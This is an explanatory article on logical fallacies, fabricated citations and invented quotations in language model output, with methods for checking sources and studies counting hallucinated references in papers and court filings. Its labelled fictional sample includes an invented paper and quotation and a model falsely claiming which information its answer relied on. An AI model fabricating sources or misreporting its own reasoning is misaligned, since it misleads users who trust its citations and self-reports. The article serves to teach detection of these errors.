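# Logical fallacies and false attributions in language model outputs

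## What counts as a fallacy, a false attribution and an unsupported claim

A language model is a computer program that developers train to continue text and then train further to answer requests. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to summarise research, draft essays and argue for or against a proposal. The text usually reads well, but it can cite a paper that does not exist, quote words that the named person never said, credit a real study with a finding it does not contain, misstate facts about people and concepts, or draw a conclusion that its own reasons do not support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. According to the report, present techniques make such failures rarer, but not rare enough for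 many high-stakes uses.

Each of these errors needs its own check. For example, a library catalogue can show whether a book exists, but not whether an argument holds.

### How a model produces text

Developers start with a very large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next at each point in the text. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In post-training, people or other models compare alternative answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable.

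A language model can write a claim without first looking it up. It generates a reference to a journal article the same way it generates a greeting, token by token. Developers can add retrieval, which gives the model documents or search results to answer from, but the model still generates its sentences about those sources in the same way, and they can misstate what the sources contain.

Fluency is therefore not evidence that a statement has a source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular date cannot work it out from others. A model can learn the format of a reference as it learns spelling, since surname, year, title and journal come in a regular order and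 titles in a field resemble one another. But, as with a birthday, it cannot work out from these patterns whether a particular person wrote a particular paper in a particular year.

In May 2025 the same researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The titles were plausible for a computer scientist's dissertation, but all the titles and years were wrong. The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. The appropriate response was to abstain by saying that it did not know or could not tell.

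### Unsupported and false are different things

Researchers usually call such output hallucination, but they do not all define the term the same way. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They also mention a common alternative definition, which is output that is not grounded in the training data or the user's request.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on a mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, shows the gap between the two most clearly. The framework starts from a finite set of statements and a probability distribution over the documents that a model could learn from. A "fact" is any statement that can appear in those documents. A model hallucinates if it gives a probability above zero to a statement that cannot appear in them, whether or not that statement is true. If the documents are Wikipedia, a true statement missing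 from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, but a mistake that Wikipedia contains does not.

An unsupported claim is a statement given as fact for which neither the text nor the model's information gives adequate grounds, whether or not it is true. If a model guesses a birthday correctly and states it as fact, the claim is true but still unsupported. A reader who confirms the date has very little more reason to trust the next one the model gives.

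Some unsupported claims start with a false premise, which is an untrue assumption built into a user's question. An example is "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", since Einstein won only one. A model that answers with a year has accepted the false premise and also made up a date.

### What a fallacy is

Logicians mostly use the word "fallacy" for a kind of bad argument, though in everyday speech it often just means a popular false belief. An argument consists of reasons, called premises, and a conclusion they are meant to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses the working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is.

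A stricter version is called the standard definition. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin gave it as an argument "that seems to be valid but is not so". An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A fallacy must therefore meet three conditions: it is an argument, it is invalid, and it appears valid.

Hamblin presented this as the view he found in other people's books. He called the usual textbook chapter on fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". One of his objections, as Palomar College's *What is a Fallacy?* summarises it, was that many of the fallacies on the classical lists do not meet the classical definition. The clearest example is begging the question, which has been on the lists since Aristotle. Someone who argues that free speech benefits the state because it is in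 the community's interest for everyone to speak freely is using the conclusion as its own reason. Since the premise and the conclusion are the same statement, the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid.

The standard definition is also too broad. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever, a rash and a positive test reasons well, but the inference is deductively invalid because the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. If it also looks valid to somebody, the definition makes it a fallacy. The words "looks valid to somebody" are another problem, because an argument may mislead one reader but not another.

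Hamblin may have overstated how standard the definition was. In *The Straw Thing of Fallacy Theory*, Hansen (2002) checked Hamblin's claim against the definitions in mid-century textbooks and earlier logic books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites that work for the judgement that acceptance was not nearly as wide as Hamblin suggested. Hamblin's criticisms of the definition itself do not depend on the history.

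Since 1970 theorists have offered several replacements. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, whose textbook *Logical Self-Defense* first appeared in 1977, ask whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. They also drop the condition about appearance and require instead that the mistake be frequent. Their scheme suits checking model output because it separates the acceptability of a premise, which is often a question of fact, from relevance and sufficiency, which concern the step from premise to conclusion.

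A fallacy is an argument that can look sound but whose reasons do not support its conclusion. Because the definition requires support rather than validity, the doctor's inference is not a fallacy. Begging the question still is, since a statement cannot support itself. The definition also leaves out intent. Some theorists would reserve the word for deliberate deception and call the rest blunders, but most do not, and leaving out intent is convenient with language models because we can judge the argument without first settling whether there was any intent to deceive.

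### Formal and informal fallacies

A formal fallacy is an error in the logical form of an argument, whatever the subject matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives this example: if she is Brazilian, she speaks Portuguese; she does speak Portuguese; so she is Brazilian. Logicians call this form, "if P then Q; Q; so P", affirming the consequent. The argument fails because she could be from Portugal, and any argument of this form fails when Q could be true without P.

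An informal fallacy is a fault in the content or use of an argument. Someone who meets two rude waiters in a city and concludes that the whole city is rude commits a hasty generalization, and seeing why requires some knowledge of cities and sample sizes. Most named fallacies are informal. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 232 kinds from reference works and classes 24 as formal and 208 as informal. The informal ones include faults of ambiguity, inconsistency, irrelevance, insufficient evidence and unwarranted presumption. These figures count kinds of fallacy and don't measure how often each occurs in practice.

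An argument can match an invalid form and still be valid, because valid arguments have invalid forms too, as the philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out in 1981. For example, "If it rains, the street gets wet; it is raining; so the street is getting wet" is valid, but it also has the invalid form "A; B; so C". A match is therefore only a reason to examine the argument further. To show that the argument is invalid, a checker should describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

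### Whether a false attribution is a fallacy

An attribution is a statement that a named person, work or group said, wrote, found or believes something. It can be false in three main ways. In a fabricated attribution, the source or the wording does not exist. A misattribution credits real words or ideas to the wrong person or work, as when a line by one poet circulates under the name of a more famous one. A misrepresentation names a real source but distorts or overstates what it says.

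On its own, an attribution is simply true or false. It contains no reasons and no conclusion, so it cannot be a fallacy in the sense above. But writers seldom attribute a view for its own sake. They do it because the name lends weight to a claim, and then the attribution has become a premise in an argument from authority. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out the form of that argument:

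- E is an expert in subject S, and the claim A belongs to S.
- E asserts A.
- So A may plausibly be taken to be true.

Textbooks traditionally listed this form as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, a Canadian argumentation theorist, holds that many instances are reasonable, since nobody can do without doctors, engineers and other specialists. The argument is defeasible, however. It creates a presumption in favour of A, which further information can overturn. For finding that information he gives six critical questions:

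- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
- Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source?
- Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?
- Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence?

Once someone raises one of these questions, the conclusion doesn't stand until the question has an adequate answer. The person asking does not always have to prove anything first, although Walton allows that some challenges, such as an accusation of bias, may need evidence.

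A fabricated attribution to a real expert fails the opinion question ("What did E assert that implies A?") because E asserted nothing that implies A. Such attributions persuade largely because they may still pass the other questions. The expert has the credentials, works in the right field, has a reputation for honesty and may even agree with A. If the model has also invented the expert, the attribution fails the expertise question too.

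Misrepresentation also fails the opinion question, but a hurried reader can miss this because E did assert something, even though it doesn't go as far as A. With a misattribution, the checker has to ask the questions again about the person who really made the statement, who may not be an expert. Vague attribution, such as "experts agree" or "studies show", identifies no E to ask the questions about. Walton calls the failure to name the expert one of the most common problems in everyday appeals to expert opinion.

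Reference works disagree about whether misquoting an expert makes an argument fallacious. *Misleading Appeal to Authority*, a page on the Fallacy Files website, classifies misquotation as a factual error rather than a logical one, because it gives the argument a false premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes misquotation among the things that make an appeal to authority fallacious. Much of the dispute is about how to define a fallacy. The encyclopedia also reports a widely accepted definition under which a single unjustified premise is enough to make an argument fallacious, and almost any fabricated reference in an argument would meet that definition.

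The narrower answer is more useful to a checker, who can start by assuming that E did assert A in the words given. If the argument would then be reasonable, the fault is only a false attribution. If it would still be poor, for instance because E is a chemist and A is about tax law, it also contains a fallacy, which correcting the quotation would not remove. The distinction matters because logical analysis takes the premises as given, so it cannot reveal that a quotation was invented.

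Some named fallacies involve a false report. In a straw man, somebody distorts an opponent's view to make it easier to refute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person holds that industrialization causes global warming, and a critic refutes the claim that industrialization causes all the ills of mankind. The person never made the wider claim, and refuting it would not refute the narrower one. Quoting out of context is another example, with its own entry in The Fallacy Files. In these cases the checker should record the misrepresentation and the bad inference separately.

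Exposing a false attribution does not show that the attributed claim is false. Walton uses an example from the philosopher John Pollock in which an observer sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The observer has lost a reason for thinking the object is red, but it may still be red. Similarly, someone who finds that an expert never made the claim attributed to them has lost a reason to believe it, but the claim may still be true. Declaring it false because an argument for it has failed is a formal fallacy.

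### A catalogue of the errors

The last entry in the table, self-attribution, is a model's statement of which supplied information its answer depended on. Like any attribution, it can be false, but readers can't check it against published sources.

| Error | What goes wrong | One-line test |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | The text cites a paper, book, case or web page that nobody produced | Does an independent catalogue or the publisher list a work with this title, author and year? |
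| Invented quotation | The text puts words in quotation marks that the person never used | Does the exact wording occur in a text or recording by that person? |
| Misattribution | The words or idea are real but belong to someone else | Who is the earliest person on record with them? |
| Misrepresentation | A real source says something different or weaker | Does a particular passage in the source support the claim at full strength? |
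| Vague attribution | The text appeals to "experts" or "research" without a name | Could a reader tell whom or what to look up? |
| False claim about a person | A date, post, award or deed is wrong | Does a record independent of the model's text confirm it? |
| Invented or misdescribed concept | Nobody uses the term, or specialists use it in another sense | Does a standard work in the field define it this way? |
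| Accepted false premise | The answer builds on an untrue assumption in the question | Is what the question takes for granted true? |
| Formal fallacy | The logical form does not carry the premises to the conclusion | Could the premises all be true and the conclusion false? |
| Informal fallacy | The content of the premises is irrelevant, too thin, ambiguous or circular | If the premises are true, do they give enough reason for the conclusion? |
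| False account of the model's own reasons | The answer depended on something other than what the model named | Does the answer change when only the information in question changes? |

The test for a formal fallacy applies only to arguments meant to be conclusive. Plenty of good everyday reasoning would fail it, such as the doctor's inference from the rash.

A single sentence can contain several of these errors. Someone reviewing "Research shows that, as Darwin said, only the strong survive" would need to check at least the research, the quotation and whether the phrase describes natural selection accurately.

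### A constructed sample

The passage below is a made-up example, not real model output, and its scholar, theory, study, journal and port are fictional. In the example, a user has asked why dock workers at the port of Halvern stopped wearing helmets. The user included a year of figures on helmet use and said their supervisor attributes the change to "tidal consent".

> (1) Tidal consent theory, the idea that people's agreement with a rule fades unless somebody explains it again, comes from Ottilie Brankmoor's 2011 paper "The Ebb of Agreement" in the *Northern Review of Work and Rules*. (2) As Brankmoor put it, "A rule that nobody has explained this year is a rule that nobody has agreed to." (3) A 2016 study by Dravik and Osterlane proved that explaining a safety rule every month makes workers follow it. (4) Brankmoor trained as a lawyer before she turned to sociology. (5) If workers no longer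 agree with a rule, they stop following it, and your figures show that workers at Halvern have stopped wearing helmets, so they no longer agree with the helmet rule. (6) I based this conclusion on your figures alone, not on your supervisor's view.

Nothing in the wording gives the errors away. For each sentence, the facts of the story are these:

1. The journal exists, but its 2011 volume contains no such paper. Brankmoor set out the theory in a book of 2014.
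2. The sentence occurs in none of Brankmoor's writings, lectures or interviews.
3. Dravik and Osterlane did publish a study in 2016. It followed 64 workers at one port for three months and found that those who remembered a recent explanation followed the rule somewhat more often. The authors wrote that they could not tell which was the cause and which the effect.
4. Brankmoor trained as a nurse.
5. The argument affirms the consequent. Workers who fully agree with a helmet rule will also stop wearing helmets if the port runs out of them.
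6. When the user deletes the supervisor's remark and repeats the request ten times, with everything else unchanged, the model blames a shortage of helmets every time. With the remark in place, it blames fading agreement every time.

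## Checking that a cited source exists

A checker should first confirm that a cited source exists, because nobody can compare a quotation or a finding with a nonexistent source. This check also gives a definite answer, whereas two careful readers can disagree about whether a source supports a claim.

A reference has several parts, including the authors, year, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher) and sometimes an identifier. A model can get some of these right and others wrong, so finding that the author and journal are real isn't enough to confirm that the article exists. A citation with the wrong page number may still refer to a real article.

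### The lookup in four steps

1. Look up the identifier. Most recent journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the publisher registers. Books have an ISBN, many court rulings have an official citation, and preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review, usually have a number in their archive. If the identifier leads to the work in the reference, go to step 3. If it leads nowhere or to something else, the work may still exist, so go to step 2. Always read the title at the other end of a link. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, show a reference to a 2022 article on AI for language learning that nobody wrote. Its link worked, but it led to a real article about a language model.

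2. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in a scholarly index such as Google Scholar or OpenAlex and then in a general search engine. For a book, use a library catalogue. If nothing turns up, drop the quotation marks and try the least common words of the title together with the first author's surname, since the reference may paraphrase a real title.

3. Compare the authors, year and venue. Some differences are harmless. A paper can come out first as a preprint and later in a journal, under two dates. In a sample of 250 quantum computing papers, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found both versions for 112.

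4. Open the work, in a copy from the publisher, a library or the court. If no search has found an article, open the journal's table of contents for the cited volume and look at the cited pages. Search indexes leave things out, so a complete table of contents is much better evidence that an article does not exist. A copy supplied by the model proves nothing, since a model can generate the text of an article as well as its title.

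A second AI tool is a poor substitute for these steps. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval.

### Invented works, corrupted references and typing errors

People made mistakes in references long before language models existed, so a checker who finds a mismatch has to decide what kind of mismatch it is.

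| What happened | What the lookup shows | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | One work clearly fits. The difference is a missing letter, two swapped digits or a dropped subtitle | A slip to correct |
| Real work, corrupted details | One work is recognisable, but the reference paraphrases its title, lists the wrong co-authors or names another journal | A real source with a wrong reference. Use the real work for all later checks |
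| Invented work | No search finds the title, and the cited pages do not exist or hold something else | A nonexistent source |

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) made similar distinctions when they compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They ignored misspellings and a few missing words. They classed each remaining case as a "rephrased title" if a similar paper by the listed authors was at the cited location, or as "fully mysterious" if they could find no such paper. They counted 38 of these in 13 of the 353 papers, and all 38 were in the 2025 proceedings.

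Author lists showed the same pattern. Misspelled names, reversed names and missing co-authors were common throughout, but 46 references in 2025 had more than half of the listed authors wrong, compared with none in 2021. This suggests that human mistakes usually leave a reference recognisable, and that a wrong title that reads well deserves more suspicion. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from four conferences in one field and people sometimes paraphrase titles from memory. The researchers also could not show that AI had produced any particular reference. None of the papers' authors acknowledged using it for citations, although all four conferences required them to disclose AI use.

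Some cases fall between the last two rows of the table. Sakai and colleagues used a workable rule for them, which counts a reference as nonexistent if no matching work turns up or if the closest work differs in at least two of the main details, such as title, authors, venue and page numbers.

### Sentence 1 of the sample passage

The first sentence of the sample credits tidal consent theory to Ottilie Brankmoor's 2011 paper "The Ebb of Agreement" in the *Northern Review of Work and Rules*. It gives no identifier, so the checker searches for the exact title and finds nothing. A looser search for "tidal consent" with the surname finds Brankmoor's 2014 book.

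The book has the right author and subject, but it was published in 2014 and the citation is to a 2011 journal article, so by the two-details rule it is a different work. A hurried checker might mistake it for the one the model meant. The last step is to check the journal. It exists, but its 2011 table of contents doesn't list the paper, and a search of its other years, in case only the date is wrong, doesn't find it either.

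The cited source does not exist, but the scholar and the journal do, so a checker who had looked up only those two might have stopped there.

The verdict applies only to the reference. Brankmoor did set out the theory, so the sentence credits the right person. A writer can fix the citation by opening the 2014 book, confirming that it contains the theory, and citing it instead.

### How often research papers cite works that do not exist

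Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed journal articles. The archives were arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

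Their program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large indexes, finding matches for 95.1% of the references. Most of the others were also real, but often the title belonged to a non-academic source or the program had extracted it incorrectly. The researchers used a language model to discard the non-academic sources and re-extract the other titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

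Some references stayed unmatched even then, as some had before language models existed. The researchers therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline. It was fairly stable until late 2022, rose sharply in 2023 and climbed fastest from the middle of 2024. Only the excess over the baseline counts as hallucinated:

| Archive | Excess as a share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
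|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly estimates stop in August. If the trends continued to December, the four archives took in 146,932 hallucinated references during 2025. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but nearly two thirds of the August excess was in PubMed Central, where every article had passed peer review.

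These rates are far below those in experiments that ask a model for references and then check them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of the references were hallucinated. The two kinds of rate are not directly comparable, because many references in published papers never came from a model, and authors catch some of the invented ones before they submit.

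#### Why the estimate cannot convict a single reference

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 references went unmatched before language models and that 14 do now. The method attributes the extra 4 to language models, but it cannot show which of the 14 they are. Each of the 14 has a 4/14, or about 29%, chance of being one of them. The other 10 are the usual obscure reports and badly parsed titles. With these numbers, an editor who accused an author because of one unmatched reference would be wrong more often than right. To settle a particular case, somebody has to go through the four steps.

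The estimate also holds only if the rate of ordinary errors has not changed. If authors had begun to cite more sources that the indexes miss, the method would count those as hallucinations too. The main evidence against this explanation is that the excess is larger in papers whose wording shows more signs of AI writing, and that estimated AI use and the hallucination rate have a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv subfields.

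The test also misses some false citations. A real title with invented authors passes, as does an invented title that several papers already cite, because the researchers accepted consistent citation of the same title in Google Scholar as a sign that the work exists. They think their figures are very likely a lower bound.

#### Where the invented references are

Few papers are full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore likely to miss invented references. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, checking five at random gives a one in eight chance of finding it.

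A famous author's name doesn't show that a cited source exists, either. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match any real author's profile than those in comparable real references. But the names that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations. The real references in the same papers also skewed toward prominent researchers, which suggests that models favor them even when citing real work.

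Existing safeguards catch only a minority of hallucinated references. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, though the manuscripts they reject contain more hallucinated references than the ones they accept. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get past the moderators. They also found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. A reference list in a peer-reviewed article therefore needs the same check as one in a chatbot's answer.

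#### Counts of confirmed cases

Sakai and colleagues worked on a smaller scale but confirmed each case by hand. They took all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), with 741,656 references between them. They kept the references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues, and a program compared each title with those in several databases. It scored the similarity of two titles as

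1 − d / L,

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and L is the length of the longer title. Anything below 0.9 went to a person. "The Ebb of Agreement" has 20 characters, so a version with one letter missing scores 0.95 and passes as a typing error. "The Tide of Agreement" is four changes away and scores 0.81, so a person would have to look at it.

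The program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed a nonexistent reference in 295 papers. Of these, 20 appeared in 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). More than half came from one conference, EMNLP 2025, where 3.7% of papers had a nonexistent reference.

Nine in ten of the flagged papers had no confirmed invented references, so one failed title search is weak evidence that a source doesn't exist. Several failed searches in the same reference list are stronger evidence. Of the papers with a single flagged reference, 5% had an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

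Bienz and colleagues summarise the best-publicised counts, which concern NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. One investigation reported at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 (20%). GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, separately found 50 submissions with invented references that reviewers had not flagged, and then more than 100 invented references in published NeurIPS papers. Authors and reviewers could not use GPTZero's citation checker at the time. AI use is especially high at these conferences, so the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for other fields.

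### What models do to references when they can search

Most of the experiments with very high rates tested models without web search. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. They gave each model the title and first author of a real paper and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a format many researchers use to store references. Writing agents, programs that use a language model to search the literature and draft papers, produce such entries in bulk.

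The test used 931 papers from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. It produced 2,793 entries, each scored on up to nine fields. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The most common error was a missing field (10.1% of fields). Another 3.5% of fields were partly right, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% belonged to a different paper or another version of the same one.

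Accuracy depended most on how well known the paper was. It was 92.7% for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new for the models to have learned. The models searched the web for more than 97% of those recent papers, so a failure to search does not explain the drop. Accuracy fell most on page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%. It fell less on the authors field, but that test was easy because it required only the first author's surname, which was already in the request. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, accuracy on that field fell by about 11 percentage points overall.

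The errors followed two patterns. In some entries, the authors, title and venue were all wrong, which means the model had described another work, and a checker has to search again. In others, only one field was wrong, and a checker can correct it.

Looking up the identifier also helps correct faulty entries. The researchers built a tool that fetches a paper's stored record without using a model, then had the models revise their entries against that record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

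Every request in this test named a real paper, so the test could not measure how often a model invents a work. Newer models seem to do so less often. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a wholly invented reference in any attempt, although the references it gave consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. Yet Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off of invented references in published papers up to the end of their data. These findings can both be true because papers appear months after they are written, more people use the tools each year, and not everyone uses the newest model. If the shift continues, checkers will find fewer invented works and more real ones cited with wrong details.

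### Invented court cases

Courts have had to deal with invented citations since 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in New York, lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT and relied on at least six rulings that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged the rulings, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

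The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

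With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material, so inventions that nobody noticed are missing. The count also doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, and the number has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The 117 so far in the fourth quarter cover less than two months. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

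An English ruling shows how hard it can be to say what a false citation is. In October 2026 the High Court decided a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) decision to continue prosecuting a child. The prosecutor's written record referred three times to a 2024 authority, *R v J*. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that both sides agreed no such decision exists. The prosecutor said the citation was an error for *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision.

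*CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the record placed *R v J* in the Court of Appeal and gave it a number there. The two-details rule makes *R v J* an invented case because its year, court and number all differ from those of *R v JTB*, even though the names are close enough for a slip. The child's lawyers added that the principles credited to *R v J* could not be found in *R v JTB* either. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the challenge. They held that the issue was whether the principles were wrong in law, and they had already dismissed the arguments that the principles were wrong.

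The court did not say how the citation arose. Bot Mutiny relays the Guardian's understanding that it came from an AI answer in a web search. The origin is clearer in a Quebec appeal of August 2026, reported in The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026). A man who represented himself in a dispute with his ex-wife cited four nonexistent rulings generated by ChatGPT. He filed them even though a lawyer had told him they did not exist.

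American cases can be looked up for free on CourtListener, a website of the nonprofit Free Law Project that shows which case a citation belongs to. A version for developers matches whole documents against more than 18 million citations. Hicks points out that even when a citation matches a real case, a later court may have overturned that case, or the case may not support the point the lawyer cites it for.

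### Where the check fails

The lookup can miss a work that exists. Rao and Callison-Burch searched specialist databases for papers known to be real. DBLP, an index of computer science, had 216 of their 247 AI papers but only 22 of their 250 quantum computing papers, most of which had appeared in physics journals. PubMed, the main index of medicine, returned 148 of 250 papers from medical journals.

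Coverage is worse for books, book chapters, theses, official reports and anything not in English. A conference volume printed in Budapest in the 1970s may be listed only in a few library catalogues, under a Hungarian title that appears in translation in the reference. The checker should search in the original language and script, try the national library and the publisher, and ask a librarian. If all that fails and there is no table of contents to check, the checker should record the source as "not found", which is a weaker verdict than "nonexistent".

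A lookup can also appear to succeed when the cited work doesn't exist, and this error is harder to notice. Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in other papers' reference lists. Once a paper cites an invented article, that article can get its own entry, which another author may copy in good faith. Zhao and colleagues found that entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024 in all four archives they studied. This is one reason Sakai and colleagues oppose penalising authors for an invented reference alone. A checker can guard against this error by seeing whether the entry leads to the text itself or only to papers that cite it.

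Legal databases have a similar problem. A judge who condemns an invented case usually has to name it, so a search for that name can return a genuine ruling that mentions it. A reader can tell whether the cited case exists only by checking for an entry for the case itself.

A text found under the cited title may not be the real source. Bienz and colleagues found one reference whose paper was not at the cited location, but a text with the exact title was on ResearchGate, where anyone can create a profile and upload work. The text had bullet points instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the deadline for the conference that later published the citing paper, and about 40 similar uploads have since appeared on the same profile.

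## Checking that a named person said the quoted words

A writer who quotes a named person claims that the person used those exact words. Even if the quotation is attributed to a real book by that person, someone still has to find the words in it to confirm the claim. A sentence that sounds like the person is not confirmation either, because language models are good at generating sentences that fit a known speaker's subject and opinions.

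### The check in four steps

1. Find the earliest traceable source. If the text names a source, open it and search for the words. If it names none, pick the least common run of five or six words and search for it in quotation marks, first in a general search engine and then in a book search and a news archive. Follow the results back to something the person wrote or said, such as a book, a transcript or a recording. Pages that only repeat the quotation don't count, however many there are, since quotations drift to famous people even without AI.

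2. Compare the wording from the first word to the last. Search for the second half separately, because a real opening can have an invented ending. For a translated quotation, find the published translation or the original.

3. Confirm the speaker, the date and the context. The words may appear in an author's book but belong to a character, an interviewer or an opponent whom the author is quoting. Read the paragraphs on either side.

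4. Ask the speaker where possible. Ask whether they used these words and where, not whether they agree with them. People can agree with a sentence that they never said.

The check can turn up six different problems, and they need different corrections:

| What happened | What the check finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Nothing by the person contains the sentence or anything close to it | Delete the quotation |
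| Real words, wrong credit | The words are in someone else's work, or in another work by the same person | Change the credit |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | The person expressed the idea in other words | Remove the quotation marks or quote the real passage |
| Quotation altered during editing | Part of the wording matches, and an earlier draft may have all of it right | Restore the original words |
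| Invented speaker | No independent record of the person exists | Delete the quotation and the speaker |
| Credit left out | The words have a known author whom the text doesn't name | Add the name |

The table includes missing credits because readers may take uncredited words for the writer's own or the model's. But a missing credit is not a false attribution, since the text doesn't attribute the words to anyone.

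### Sentence 2 of the sample passage

The second sentence of the sample is "As Brankmoor put it, 'A rule that nobody has explained this year is a rule that nobody has agreed to.'" It gives no source. A reader would assume that the words come from the paper in the first sentence, but that paper does not exist.

The checker searches for "nobody has explained this year" and finds nothing. The checker then searches a copy of Brankmoor's 2014 book, which contains the theory but neither the sentence nor a close version of it. Neither appears in her articles, recorded lectures or interviews. At this point the checker should record "not found". When Brankmoor replies that she never said or wrote the sentence, the checker can record an invented quotation.

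The sentence is convincing because it fairly summarizes her theory. The writer can therefore paraphrase it and cite the 2014 book.

### A book with 26 failed quotations

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs the nonprofit Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. A week later, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* in The New York Times reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper had reviewed. The newspaper had checked with the people quoted, and their replies point to several kinds of error.

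The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she never made a remark comparing AI models to a mirror. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it and were wrong. One began with the claim that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", but Barrett holds that emotions are not reactions at all.

Rosenbaum's book quoted Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, and credited the words to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had said them in a 2023 radio interview. A checker who searched only *Artificial Unintelligence* would not have found the quotation and might have wrongly concluded that it was invented. Broussard told the newspaper that it looked like either an AI hallucination or a misattribution.

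The philosopher Lee McIntyre confirmed the first half of a quotation but not the second, about displacing truth "as a societal value". He said that to his knowledge he had never used that phrase, but that the ideas agreed with his work and somebody could describe it that way without quotation marks. If the newspaper had asked only whether the quotation represented his views, he might well have said yes.

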